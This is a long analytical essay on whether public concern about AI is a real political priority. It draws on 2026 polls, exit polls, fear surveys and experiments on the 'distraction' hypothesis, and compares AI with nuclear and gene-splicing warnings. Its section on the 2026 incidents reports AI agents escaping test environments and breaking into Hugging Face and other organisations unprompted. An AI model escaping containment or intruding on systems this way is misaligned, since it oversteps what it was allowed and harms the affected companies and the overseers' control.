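People had warned about technology they were building before AI. In June 1945 seven scientists at the Chicago laboratory of the US atomic bomb project, led by James Franck, urged the government not to use the bomb on Japan without warning. They predicted that a surprise attack would start an arms race and proposed demonstrating the weapon in an uninhabited place. Their report was secret, and the government bombed Hiroshima and Nagasaki that August.

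Once the project was no longer secret, scientists from it founded a federation and a magazine, the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, and campaigned for civilian and international control of atomic energy. They had some success at home, where Congress put it under a civilian commission in 1946, but talks on international control failed.

The public heard the warning but was not greatly troubled by it at first. Surveys from 1946, published by Leonard Cottrell and Sylvia Eberhart in 1948, found that almost everyone knew about the bomb but few people worried about it very much. Concern grew in the 1950s, after radioactive fallout from weapons tests sickened Japanese fishermen and spread around the world. According to the historian Paul Boyer, 64 percent of Americans named nuclear war as the country's most urgent problem in 1959, but only 16 percent did in 1964. Between those years, the United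 States, Britain and the Soviet Union agreed to stop testing above ground, although the American stockpile was still growing. Concern seems to have followed fallout, crises and treaties more closely than the builders' warnings or the number of weapons.

### The gene-splicing moratorium of 1974

Molecular biologists warned about recombinant DNA, or gene splicing, before it had caused any harm. In July 1974 Paul Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to postpone certain experiments, including ones that might give bacteria new antibiotic resistance or genes from tumour viruses. Researchers appear to have complied for about seven months. In February 1975 some 140 people met at Asilomar in California and replaced the moratorium with safety rules that were stricter for experiments judged more dangerous.

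Public concern rose after the scientists' own concern had begun to ease. In 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, temporarily stopped the riskier gene-splicing experiments at Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. A board of local residents recommended allowing the work with extra safeguards. Congress considered several bills in 1977 and 1978 but passed none. By then many biologists thought they had overstated the danger, and James Watson publicly regretted signing the 1974 letter. The alarm faded as laboratories worked for years without causing an epidemic, though gene splicing became controversial again when GM food reached the shops.

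Commercial pressures were much weaker than in AI, but they existed. Two signatories of the letter, Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer, had developed a basic method of gene splicing, and Stanford University applied for a patent on it in November 1974. Boyer co-founded the biotechnology company Genentech in 1976. The physicists had worked for a government and had no product to sell to the public.

The biologists also stopped their work before negotiating the rules, which made their warning credible. Their field was small, and a delay of several months did little harm to most laboratories. AI companies have more to lose and are trying to negotiate the rules before they stop. They also can't rely on a long record of safe work to reassure the public, as the biologists eventually could, because AI agents had already broken into other companies' computers before Amodei called for a slowdown.

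## Whether concern about AI is a priority or only an opinion

Most Americans tell pollsters they are worried about AI. This counts as agreement without priority only if few of them also rank AI among the issues that matter most. The US congressional elections of November 2026 offered a test, because pollsters asked voters about AI alongside other issues and some candidates campaigned on the data centres that run it.

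### What people agree with

Labow (2026), in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, reports a survey of 2,140 US adults by the Associated Press-NORC Center for Public Affairs Research (AP-NORC) from 24 to 28 September 2026. Sixty-four percent said AI was developing too quickly in the United States, 8 percent said too slowly, and about a quarter said the pace was right. Majorities of both Democrats (76 percent) and Republicans (54 percent) said it was developing too quickly. About eight in ten adults thought keeping AI under human control should be an extremely or very important priority for the government, and about as many thought the same about protecting workers.

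Respondents could call every goal on the list very important, so these answers show agreement but not priority. In the same week, Quinnipiac University asked about a tradeoff, and 86 percent supported independent safety standards even if they slowed AI development, according to EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026). But people who already think AI is moving too fast would see a slowdown as a benefit, so for most of them, supporting the standards didn't mean giving anything up.

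### One percent or 44 percent

Pollsters measure priority in three main ways. They ask an open question, ask people to choose from a list, or ask them to rate each issue separately. AI looks unimportant in answers to open questions and moderately important when people rate each issue separately.

Gallup asks Americans an open question: "What do you think is the most important problem facing this country today?" *Most Important Problem* shows that in September 2026, 30 percent named the government or poor leadership, 13 percent the cost of living and 10 percent immigration. Gallup has no separate category for AI. The closest is "advancement of computers/technology", which 1 percent mentioned, and it had not exceeded 1 percent in any month since December 2025. Some people who feared losing their jobs to AI may have answered "unemployment", but only 1 percent gave that answer in September, so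 counting all of them would raise the total to about 2 percent.

Pew Research Center (2026) got a similar result in July 2026 with a different open-ended question, which asked voters to name the one issue they most wanted their local candidates for Congress to talk about. Economic issues came first with 29 percent, and fewer than 4 percent of voters named AI.

Far more people call AI important when they rate each issue separately. In Pew Research Center's *Economy Ranks as Top Issue in Midterms for All Voters* (2026), published in October, 44 percent of registered voters called AI very important to their vote, placing it 11th of 16 issues and far behind the economy at 84 percent. In an AP-NORC survey of 1,119 adults from 8 to 12 October, 85 percent counted the economy among the most important issues in their vote, 69 percent health care and 35 percent AI, according to EconoTimes.

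The results differ mainly because of how many issues each person can name. Gallup accepts more than one answer to its open question, but the September answers add up to only 133 percent, or about 1.3 per person. The 16 percentages in Pew's October survey add up to 823, so the average voter called about eight issues very important. An issue that was fifth on every voter's list could therefore score zero on Gallup's question and 100 percent on Pew's.

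The next table compares the two for several issues.

| Issue | Very important to their vote, Pew Research Center | Most important problem, Gallup, September |
|---|---|---|
| Economy | 84% | 31%, all economic problems |
| Health care | 68% | 3% |
| Education | 62% | 1% |
| Immigration | 59% | 10% |
| Violent crime | 52% | 1%, all crime |
| AI | 44% | 1%, all technology |
| Environment and climate | 41% | 1% |

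Education and crime score no higher than technology on the open question, although many more voters call them very important. A score of 1 percent therefore shows that few people think of an issue first, but not whether they consider it moderately important or trivial. Answers about abortion showed a similar gap in 2022. According to The Center Square's *Economic issues are voters' top priority, polling finds*, 42 percent of voters that October called abortion extremely important to their vote, but only 4 percent of Americans had named it as the most important problem in September.

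Answers to the open question change when a danger takes over public attention. GZERO Media's *Terrorism fades as Americans’ top concern* (2026) reports that 46 percent of Americans named terrorism in the month after the attacks of 11 September 2001, compared with less than 1 percent in August 2026. A similar share named the coronavirus in April 2020. AI had had no comparable effect by September 2026.

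A poll that offers a fixed list of issues can miss concern about any issue not on it. In February 2026 the polling company Rasmussen Reports asked likely voters to choose the most important of eight issues. The options, listed in Rasmussen Reports' *Questions* (2026), included energy policy and climate change but not AI. According to Rasmussen Reports' *Midterms 2026* (2026), 48 percent chose the economy and 2 percent chose climate change. The results don't show how many voters would have chosen AI, though its omission suggests that the pollster did not expect many to.

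### AI compared with climate change

Climate change is a useful standard for AI because it is the best-documented case of a problem that people agree is real but don't treat as a priority. In 2026 the two got almost the same results whenever a pollster asked about both in the same way. About 1 percent of respondents named each in answer to Gallup's open question. In Pew's October survey AI led climate change by 44 to 41 percent, a gap that could be due to chance.

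Gallup's ratings of election issues are less direct, because the reported figure covers data-centre construction rather than AI as a whole. UA.News' *Gallup names top concerns of US voters ahead of elections* describes a telephone survey of 1,057 registered voters from 1 to 19 October. Half called the economy extremely important to their vote, and half said the same of health care. Climate change came last of 11 issues at 29 percent. EconoTimes gives 30 percent for data-centre construction, again almost the same as for climate change.

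Although these averages are similar, Pew's October figures show that climate change is a high priority for one party and a very low one for the other, while opinion about AI is less divided by party.

| Very important to their vote | Democratic voters | Republican voters | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Environment and climate policy | 66% | 15% | 51 points |
| AI | 54% | 34% | 20 points |

Among Democratic voters, climate change ranked fifth of the 16 issues and AI ninth. In these data, then, it is mostly Republican voters who give climate change low priority, while neither party's voters put AI near the top.

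Questions about voting may understate how much people care about AI, because an issue helps someone choose between candidates only if the candidates differ on it. In the September AP-NORC survey, 23 percent trusted the Democratic Party more to handle AI, 21 percent trusted the Republican Party more and 39 percent trusted neither. A voter who trusts neither party could think AI is the gravest danger facing the country and still reasonably say it would not affect their vote. This lack of difference between candidates can't explain the result of Gallup's open question, which doesn't mention voting.

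### The exit polls of November 2026

Exit polls have the advantage of covering people who voted. The Standard's *Top takeaways from the US midterm elections* says that the research company SSRS conducted the 2026 polls for a group of news organisations including the major television networks and the Associated Press. In early figures from CNN, 23 percent of voters called AI and data centres "crucial" to their vote, and another 33 percent called them a major factor. Nearly nine in ten said the cost of living was crucial or a major factor.

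The early figures add up to 56 percent. A later CBS News report, *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026), likewise says that AI data centres were a major factor for over half of voters, though not the most crucial issue. The networks update exit polls as officials count more votes, so the exact percentages may have changed, but a change of a few points would not alter the order. In another report on the exit polls, CBS News (2026) says that majorities of women, Latinos and young voters called the cost of living crucial, each a share more than twice the 23 percent of all voters who said the same of AI and data centres.

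The exit-poll question combined AI with data centres, so one voter might have been thinking about machines escaping human control, another about losing a job and a third about a building site nearby. *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology* (Saad, 2026) reports that 27 percent of workers worried that technology could make their jobs obsolete, up seven percentage points from a year earlier.

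Electricity bills were another concern. The Associated Press's *Voters' Anger at High Electricity Bills and Data Centers* (2025) reports that Democrats in Georgia defeated two Republican members of the state's utility commission a year before the midterms. Bills from the state's main electricity company had gone up six times in two years, and the company was proposing to spend $15 billion, mainly to supply data centres. A Georgia voter with this in mind could have called "AI and data centres" crucial without having any opinion about AI.

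An invented calculation shows how far such a combination can raise a result. Suppose that 35 percent of voters care about AI, 30 percent care about data centres, and caring about one makes a voter neither more nor less likely to care about the other. The share who care about at least one is then

1 − 0.65 × 0.70 ≈ 55 percent

Neither subject matters to most voters in this example, but the combined question would still produce a majority. In reality, many people probably care about both, which would make the combined share smaller.

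Voters' views of AI and data centres are related. CBS News found that most voters thought AI did more harm than good. These voters opposed having a data centre in their community, while those who expected AI to help society were more open to one. Opposition to data centres may therefore be partly a way of objecting to AI. But people who dislike a local building project may also come to dislike the technology inside it. In its polls earlier in the year, CBS News traced much of the opposition to expected effects on the environment and resources.

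Data centres also differ from catastrophic AI risk on almost every feature of the proposed profile. People can see them, those living nearby know they are affected, the bills arrive within months, and there is a company to blame. EconoTimes quotes Tamilla Triantoro, an associate professor at Quinnipiac University, as saying that AI "faces a public acceptance test when it acquires a physical address". By that account, AI became an election issue through data centres, the part of it that least resembles a hazard only specialists can detect.

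Sherrod Brown, who won a Senate seat in Ohio, and Gina Hinojosa, who was elected governor of Texas, made data centres central to their campaigns. Their victories are weak evidence that the issue changed votes, since it was a good election for Democrats and economic frustration was widespread. Most Republicans in the exit poll also opposed having a new data centre nearby, yet they mostly voted for Republican candidates. Some of those candidates may have opposed data centres too, but where they didn't, the issue mattered less to these voters than party or other issues.

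### AI among Americans' greatest fears

The best evidence that AI has become more than a minor concern comes from Chapman University's annual survey of fears. Popular Science's *For the first time, artificial intelligence is a top 10 fear* reports that 51.9 percent of Americans in 2026 were afraid or very afraid of AI harming the political process, making it the third most common fear. Fear of AI harming the economy came seventh, at 49.7 percent. Marketplace's *AI is high on the list of what Americans fear most* (2026) notes that both were more common than fear of climate change, cyberterrorism and not having enough money for the future.

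The survey ran from 7 to 21 April 2026, according to Gazzetta.gr's Greek news report *Η τεχνητή νοημοσύνη μπήκε για πρώτη φορά στους 10 μεγαλύτερους φόβους*. The 1,221 respondents answered before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July and before most of the election campaign, so fear of AI was already common without those events.

AI entered the top ten in 2026 because other fears had become less common, while the level of fear about AI had barely changed. In Chapman University's *The Chapman Survey of American Fears Wave 11 High to Low* (2025), 49.2 percent feared AI replacing people at work, which ranked 17th. In 2026, almost the same percentage, for a different question about AI, ranked seventh. Fear of corrupt officials, the most common in both years, fell from 69.1 to 61.1 percent, and fear of a loved one becoming seriously ill fell from 58.9 to 51.8 percent.

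The choice of questions also affected the ranking. Chapman asked about AI in 2015, 2024 and 2025, although Popular Science says it did so for the first time in 2026. The 2026 questions about AI's effects on politics and the economy do seem to have been new. If Chapman had asked them in 2025 and received the same answers, the fear of AI harming politics would have ranked about 13th that year. Popular Science also points out that the margin of error, 3.79 percentage points, makes the order from third to tenth place almost a toss-up.

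Fearing something is also different from considering it a political priority. Respondents rated each fear on a list, so the survey measures how strongly they reacted to AI when prompted, not whether they would have raised it themselves. About as many people feared a loved one's illness as feared AI's effect on politics, but few would call a relative's health the country's most important problem. Still, people reacted more strongly to AI than to most dangers on a long list, which would be surprising if they were only agreeing with a pollster to be polite.

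Gazzetta.gr reports that 46 percent of people who used AI at least weekly feared its effect on politics, compared with 55 percent of those who never used it. Uğur and Dursun, however, found slightly more anxiety among users, so whether using AI calms people may depend on the country, the question or the kind of user.

### Outside the United States

Evidence from other countries is much scarcer and mostly older. Between March and October 2025, Gallup asked people in 107 countries to name their own country's most important problem. About 1,000 people aged 15 or over took part in each country, according to Axios' *The economy is the world's most important problem, but not America's* (2026). Gallup's *The World’s Most Important Problem* (2026) reports that the leading answers worldwide concerned the economy, work, governance and safety.

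So AI was not one of the world's leading concerns in 2025, although some people who gave answers about work may have feared that AI would replace them. Differences between countries had more to do with prices and politics than with AI. The Associated Press's *Americans are exceptionally anxious about their political system, new Gallup polling shows* (2026) reports that 57 percent of adults in Ireland named economic problems or affordability, while about a third of Americans named politics and government.

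The survey finished before the AI incidents of 2026, so opinion abroad may have changed since. It also can't show whether people elsewhere agree that AI is dangerous, because an open question about problems measures only which ones people consider most important. The American results should not be taken as typical, particularly those about data centres, because views on data centres depend on local electricity prices and building plans.

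### From 2024 to the 2026 elections

In 2024 and 2025, many Americans were concerned about AI, but few treated it as a priority. About half were more concerned than excited about AI in 2024, and nearly half feared that it would replace workers. But none of the ten most common fears in Chapman University's *What Scares You?* (2024) was about AI, and in December 2025 only 1 percent of Americans named technology as the country's most important problem, according to a monthly report from Gallup (2026). There is too little evidence to say much about 2023.

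Political professionals still regarded AI as a minor election issue in the spring of 2026. In a survey reported in Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026), only 6 percent of senior congressional staff included AI or data centres among the three issues they expected to matter most to voters, while 93 percent included inflation and the cost of living. They were right that the cost of living would matter more, but they may have underestimated how many voters would care about AI at all, since more than half of voters later called AI and data centres at least a major factor.

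By November, AI was a middling issue for the electorate as a whole but a crucial one for perhaps a quarter of voters, if data centres count as part of AI. Most Americans still share the concern about AI without making it a priority, but this is no longer true of that minority. It is unclear how many voters changed their minds during 2026, because ratings of AI alone can't be compared with ratings of AI and data centres together.

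The description probably still holds for catastrophic AI risk. Most Americans say they are concerned that AI could threaten human survival, but the election polls did not measure how important that danger was to voters separately from jobs, bills and buildings. If only some of the 23 percent were thinking of catastrophe, the share of voters who treated it as crucial was smaller.

The feature is weak evidence that AI belongs with climate change rather than with the technologies that the public feared more than experts did. Each person can put only one issue first, so most issues that people call important won't become priorities. Americans treat education and crime much the same way on Gallup's open question, and they treated the labelling of GM food that way in 2013.

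## Whether present-day AI harms strengthen or displace concern about catastrophe

In the same week of September 2026, Americans could read about AI agents breaking into companies' computers and about the possible extinction of humanity. The *distraction hypothesis* is that talk of catastrophic AI risk draws attention away from present-day AI harms. Conversely, present-day harms might draw concern away from catastrophe, or they might add to that concern by making a catastrophe easier to believe in.

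Knowing how warnings about catastrophe affect concern about present-day harms doesn't tell us how those harms affect concern about catastrophe. Reading about extinction might leave people's views on fraud unchanged, while news of a fraud made them more afraid of AI in general. The effect of present-day harms matters more for the gap between experts and the public, because it bears on whether public concern about catastrophe will grow as AI does more visible damage.

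### The case that doomsday talk distracts

The distraction hypothesis became prominent in 2023. *Big bang, low bar* discusses a *Nature* editorial from that year that described fearful stories about existential risk as unconstructive and called for serious discussion of actual risks instead. According to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, Britain's House of Lords also concluded that fears for human existence were exaggerated and must not distract policymakers from more immediate problems.

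These critics could mean that individuals will worry less about bias or fraud once they have heard about extinction. They could also mean that governments, newspapers and research funders will spend less time and money on present harms. Surveys can test the first claim much more easily than the second.

### Three experiments with headlines

The best test of the claim about individuals is Hoes and Gilardi's *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). They ran three experiments with 10,800 people and registered their hypotheses in advance so that they could not fit them to the results. The first, in February 2024, had 3,000 American participants. The second, in May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third, in June, had 4,800 Americans. All were recruited through Prolific, a website that finds people for surveys. The samples were balanced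 for gender and political ideology but were not random samples of either country.

One group read five headlines, each with a short opening text, that presented AI as a threat to humanity's existence. A second group read about AI's immediate harms, a third about its benefits, and a control group read nothing. To keep the style constant, the researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the manner of the *New York Times*.

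Participants then rated existential risks, immediate risks and benefits. In the first experiment, they rated only how capable AI was of causing each outcome, in a question that mixed capability with likelihood. The second experiment replaced this with separate questions on how likely each outcome was within ten years and how significant its impact would be if it happened. In the third, participants rated capability, likelihood and impact.

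The existential headlines raised ratings of AI's capability to cause existential risk by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and by 0.25 in the third. The next table shows their effect on ratings of immediate harms. The last column gives the probability of a result at least that large if the headlines had no effect, adjusted for the number of tests.

| Rating of immediate harms | Experiment | Scale | Effect of existential headlines | Adjusted P |
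|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | First | 1 to 5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| Capability | Third | 1 to 5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Capability | Third | 1 to 10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood | Second | 1 to 10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood | Third | 1 to 10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact | Second | 1 to 10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact | Third | 1 to 10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

Six of the seven effects are increases, though only one is statistically clear. The seventh is a fall of 0.42 points in perceived impact, which narrowly misses the usual 0.05 threshold after adjustment. This fall, in the second experiment, is the only sign of distraction in the experiments. It did not recur in the third, which was larger but also differed in other ways. Half of the second sample was British, and participants in the second experiment each rated one statement of each kind, while those in the third rated them all.

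A result that is not statistically significant can still hide a real effect, so it helps to ask how large a fall the third experiment could have missed. An unadjusted P value of 0.45 for an effect of 0.11 implies a standard error of about 0.15, and hence a 95 percent confidence interval of

0.11 ± 1.96 × 0.15 ≈ −0.18 to 0.40

The same calculation for likelihood gives a range of about −0.18 to 0.32. The headlines may therefore have reduced concern about immediate harms by up to a fifth of a point on a ten-point scale, but probably not by much more.

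Participants in every group thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones. They rated the impact of both kinds, if they occurred, as roughly equal, which is hard to take literally when one of them is the end of humanity. Some people may have found the existential outcomes too implausible to imagine properly, or lowered their impact ratings because they thought those outcomes were improbable.

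Hoes and Gilardi measured the effect of one brief exposure. By 2024 their participants had lived through a year of news about AI and extinction, so any displacement might already have happened in every group, including the control. Months of repeated coverage could also have an effect that five headlines do not. Hoes was suitably cautious in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, saying that discussion of long-term risks does not *automatically* come at the expense of present problems.

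The reverse question, whether news of immediate harms strengthens or displaces concern about catastrophe, remains open. One group read such news and rated existential risk. The article charts that group's average ratings in the third experiment but gives estimated effects only for the existential headlines. The data are public, so other researchers could estimate the effect of the headlines about immediate harms too.

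### Attention in governments and newsrooms

Institutions may face a trade-off even if individuals don't, because a person can worry about two things at once but a committee can't spend the same hour on two subjects. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of how people attribute human qualities to AI, accepts that the headline experiments count against distraction in individuals. It treats the question as unresolved for agenda-setting, funding, expertise and regulatory attention, and cites work by Domínguez Hernández and colleagues arguing that influential governance agendas can leave documented harms less visible.

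*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) finds this institutional version largely unsupported, because attention to immediate concerns has not fallen and has sometimes grown alongside discussion of existential risk. It also defends the British government's 2023 AI Safety Summit, which emphasised existential risk, arguing that international meetings naturally focus on global problems. A climate summit, for instance, focuses more on warming than on local air pollution.

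Growth in attention to both present harms and catastrophe is weaker evidence against displacement than it may appear. Suppose a parliament holds 20 hearings on AI in one year, 12 of them on present harms, and 40 the next year, 15 of them on present harms. Attention to present harms has grown by a quarter, but its share has fallen from 60 to about 38 percent. Whether talk of catastrophe distracted the parliament depends on what it would otherwise have done. If fear of extinction is the reason it held 20 more hearings, that fear led to three more hearings on present harms. If it would have held 40 anyway, talk of catastrophe may have displaced nine hearings on present harms, since 60 percent of 40 is 24.

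### The finite pool of worry

The finite pool of worry hypothesis assumes that people have a limited capacity for worry, so it predicts that concern about present-day AI harms would displace concern about catastrophe, and vice versa. Elke Weber used the phrase in her 2006 article on climate change. She drew on research with Argentine farmers, whose worries about climate and politics tended to move in opposite directions even when only one of the two risks had changed.

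American belief in and concern about climate change fell as unemployment rose during the recession that began in December 2007, which seemed to confirm the idea. Matto Mildenberger and Anthony Leiserowitz (2017) tested this by following the same people from 2008 to 2011. Those whose own finances or local economies had suffered more did not lose more of their belief in climate change. They found that changes in political leaders' messages explained the decline better.

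COVID-19 was a stronger test because it gave nearly everyone a new and urgent worry within weeks. Darrick Evensen and colleagues (2021) surveyed 1,858 British residents in April 2019 and again in June 2020. They found little evidence that concern about climate change had diminished, and participants considered climate change a bigger threat than the virus. The same people answered both surveys, so a change in who took part cannot explain the result. However, climate activism in Britain rose for a year between the surveys, which could have offset some displacement.

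Matthew Sisco, Weber and colleagues (2023) measured worry and attention separately, using surveys in several countries, news coverage and social media. As attention to COVID-19 rose, attention to climate change fell, but people who became more worried about the virus did not become less worried about the climate. This agrees with the American experiment of April 2020, in which people who supported more pandemic research also tended to support more climate research.

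Applied to the AI debate, the distinction between worry and attention suggests that the critics are more likely to be right about newspapers and governments, which have limited space and time, than about what individuals fear. It also suggests that a run of AI frauds could push extinction out of the news without making anyone think extinction less likely.

Worries about different AI harms may compete even less than worries about a virus and the climate do, since the harms come from the same technology and often the same companies. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* argues that people should generally assume claims of such competition are false. Someone who learns that a company released a biased model has reason to doubt that the company will be careful with a dangerous one. But remedies for different problems can conflict, as when money for auditing hiring software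 comes out of the budget for testing whether models resist control.

### Sixteen concerns that rise and fall together

Surveys find that people who are very worried about one harm from AI tend to be more worried about others too, whereas the opposite might be true if these worries competed strongly. Travis M.'s *What concerns people about AI?*, written for the website Clearer Thinking, reports a study of 403 Americans in October 2025. Participants rated their concern about 16 possible problems from 0 ("not at all concerned") to 4 ("extremely concerned"). The problems included misinformation, scams, job losses and superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms people at essentially everything.

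Every pair of concerns had a positive correlation, with an average of 0.48, and a factor analysis found one dominant factor that accounted for about half of the variation in the answers. These are nearly the same finding. If 16 items all correlate with one another at 0.48, the first factor must account for

(1 + 15 × 0.48) / 16 ≈ 51 percent

The three greatest concerns were misinformation, scams and manipulation, and the use of AI by authoritarian governments, all of which involve people misusing the technology. On average, participants were at least "somewhat concerned" about everything on the list except the possibility of AI itself suffering.

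Hoes and Gilardi, by contrast, found that existential and immediate risks belonged to different factors. Both results can be true. A general tendency to worry about AI can coexist with separate worries about jobs and extinction, just as children who read well tend to be good at arithmetic even though the two are different skills. The results also depend on which items were included. Most of the 16 concerns were about existing harms or misuse by people, so the dominant factor mainly describes those.

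Other surveys fit the general pattern. CBS News found in September 2026 that people who expected AI to take jobs were also more pessimistic about other aspects of AI. A truck driver interviewed for the Los Angeles Times article *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) said his main concern about AI was job loss, including his own, and then brought up the killer robots of *The Terminator*.

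However, a correlation across people between worry about present harms and worry about catastrophe cannot show how one person's worries change in response to news. Suppose an anxious person rates their worry about present harms at 8 and about catastrophe at 7, and a calm person rates theirs at 3 and 2. Then a large AI fraud makes the news, and both people's ratings rise by one point for present harms and fall by one for catastrophe, to 9 and 6 for the anxious person and 4 and 1 for the calm person. Worry about fraud has displaced some worry about catastrophe in both people, but the correlation is unchanged because the anxious person still gives the higher rating on both questions.

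Differences in how people use a rating scale would also produce positive correlations. Someone who tends to choose "very concerned" for everything will appear to have 16 connected worries. Testing for displacement requires either a randomised experiment or repeated interviews with the same people.

### Messages about jobs and messages about extinction

Some campaigners see the public's greater interest in present harms as a way to get governments to reduce catastrophic AI risk. *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, by Philip Trippenbach and colleagues, argues for talking to the public about jobs and children instead of catastrophe. According to the paper, public pressure over these problems would make AI a higher political priority, and governments would then adopt measures that also reduced catastrophic risk.

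Their test used 18 messages, three on each of six themes: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction. On 20 and 21 October 2025, 1,063 Americans each answered 15 questions. Every question displayed four of the messages, and the respondent picked the most and the least compelling. An average respondent therefore saw each message about three times:

15 × 4 / 18 ≈ 3.3

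Existential risk scored lowest of the six themes overall, but the detailed results place it fourth among people aged 18 to 24, which contradicts the abstract's claim that it came last in every demographic group. Messages about weapons of mass destruction did moderately well even though they also concern mass death. The public may therefore object less to hearing about catastrophe than to hearing about one without a recognisable weapon or enemy.

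A forced choice shows which messages people prefer, but not whether any of them works. Existential risk would finish last even if it moved people a great deal, as long as the other themes moved them slightly more. One message can gain only if another loses, so the method is also unsuitable for testing whether one concern displaces another. Wording affected the results too, since a single unpopular message, about an AI therapist that made its user doubt reality, pulled down the average for the whole mental health theme.

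The authors have a stake in the subject. Two work for the Seismic Foundation, which wants to mobilise the public over AI risk, and the others work for Blue State and the Centre for Future Generations. They share the aim of reducing catastrophic risk, so they had no obvious wish to see messages about it fail. But they present the test as validation of a strategy they had already argued for, and they did not test its last step, which is whether people moved by a message about jobs go on to support limits on dangerous models. Their focus groups gave some reason for doubt, because participants who cared deeply about work rarely connected it with political action and often thought retraining was their own responsibility.

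Search data in the same paper come closer to showing how a visible harm affects concern. Searches for "AI regulation" were near zero until late August 2025, when they rose as the press covered suicides of young people who had confided in chatbots. Searches for "AI extinction" stayed extremely low throughout. A present harm seems to have created interest in regulating AI but not in extinction. Searches measure attention, though, and someone already worried about extinction would have had no particular reason to look it up.

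A direct argument about catastrophe can still change minds, at least briefly. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports on the Harvard talk of March 2026, whose audience was already unusually worried. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and co-author of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, spoke for about 13 minutes. The physicist Greg Kestin then spent 35 minutes questioning him and raising counterarguments. Among the 89 people whose before and after answers could be matched, the average estimate of the chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment rose from 50.5 to 56.9 percent.

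Most of them, 54 people, did not change their estimate, while 29 raised it and 6 lowered it. Of the 15 who had known only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimate and none lowered it. None of the ten self-described experts raised their estimate, and two lowered it. Newcomers may have had more to learn, and the experts had presumably heard the arguments before.

Soares and Kestin wrote up the survey themselves, and Soares was the speaker whose persuasiveness it measured. There was no comparison group, and people who have just listened to a speaker may feel they should agree with him, even anonymously. Another 40 people answered only the first survey. If none of them had changed their minds, the average rise would have been

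89 × 6.4 / 129 ≈ 4.4 points

The survey did not ask about present harms either, so it cannot show whether the audience became less concerned about them.

### When AI agents broke into real companies

Incidents in the summer of 2026 provided a natural test of the reverse question. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported in August that about 700 agents took part in the attack. According to Anadolu Agency, Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had breached three organisations during badly configured tests.

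These intrusions are present-day harms, but they resemble the feared catastrophe much more than fraud or a biased hiring decision does. Nobody had told the agents to attack Hugging Face. If people neglect catastrophic AI risk because they cannot recall anything like it, the intrusions should have given them an example. But if worrying about one risk leaves less worry for others, people might instead have come to see AI as another cybersecurity problem and thought less about extinction.

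The most useful series of polls comes from YouGov, which has asked Americans since 2023 how concerned they are that AI will "cause the end of the human race on Earth". It polled 20,810 people in April 2023 (YouGov, 2023) and 1,989 that November (YouGov, 2023), and later reported two polls from 2025.

| Date | Very concerned | Somewhat concerned | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2023 | 19% | 27% | 46% |
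| November 2023 | 18% | 25% | 43% |
| March 2025 | not given | not given | 37% |
| June 2025 | 16% | 27% | 43% |

Concern fell by 9 points in two years and then recovered by 6 in three months, all before the intrusions. A rise of similar size in 2026 could therefore occur without a dramatic event. The question's wording is also ambiguous, since some respondents may be reporting how worried they are given how likely they think extinction is, and others how terrible they think it would be.

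YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, published in September 2026, reports that the share of liberals concerned about that possibility rose from 42 percent in 2023 to 61 percent in 2026, while the share of conservatives went from 45 to 44 percent. If moderates fell between the two groups, the 2026 national figure was above the 43 percent of June 2025. It is unclear how much of the increase came after July.

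### Why two pollsters seemed to disagree

Reuters/Ipsos found in 2026 that 62 percent of voters thought AI could endanger humankind, about the same share as in August 2025. But YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), a report on a poll of 18 to 21 September, described a rapid increase in concern about AI.

The questions explain much of the difference. Someone who thought in 2025 that AI had a 2 percent chance of destroying humanity, and now thinks the chance is 10 percent, could say both times that AI *could* endanger humankind, so a question about possibility would miss the change. A question about the strength of concern may register it. Agreement that AI could endanger humankind may also have had little room to rise, because most of the people willing to entertain the idea already did. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* noted in 2025 that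 concern about losing control of AI was steady at around 60 percent in various polls.

Another poll supports this interpretation. The Blaze's *Most think AI could do this to humanity* (2026) reports a survey of 2,064 adults, conducted for Politico from 13 to 15 September, that offered several levels of risk. Seventeen percent said AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, 20 percent saw a significant risk and 26 percent a moderate one. The total of 63 percent is almost the same as the Reuters/Ipsos figure, but it includes people with very different degrees of alarm. It could stay constant for years while people moved from "moderate" to "significant".

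The polls also covered different populations. Reuters/Ipsos reported the views of voters, while YouGov asked all adults about extinction, including young people who seldom vote. Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) found that general concern about AI had risen mainly between 2021 and 2023 among people aged 30 and over, but was still rising among younger adults. A poll of voters would miss some of the increase among younger adults.

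Finally, the comparisons started at different times. The Reuters/Ipsos figure covers the period since August 2025, after YouGov had already recorded a recovery in concern. YouGov's comparison by ideology goes back to 2023. Concern could have risen considerably since 2023 but hardly at all since August 2025.

### Intrusions, warnings and the election

Concern about some present harms was growing before the intrusions. In June 2026 Pew Research Center found that 71 percent of Americans expected AI to reduce the number of jobs over the next 20 years, up from 64 percent in 2024. Gallup (2026) reports that 79 percent expected AI to reduce the number of US jobs within ten years, up from 73 percent in 2025. Semafor's *Americans see AI more negatively, poll finds* reports from the same Gallup research that nearly four in ten thought AI did more harm than good, up from 31 percent a year earlier. But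 Pew found little change in overall concern, with 52 percent more concerned than excited in June 2026, compared with 51 percent in August 2024.

Three later developments could have increased concern further, and each should have left a different pattern.

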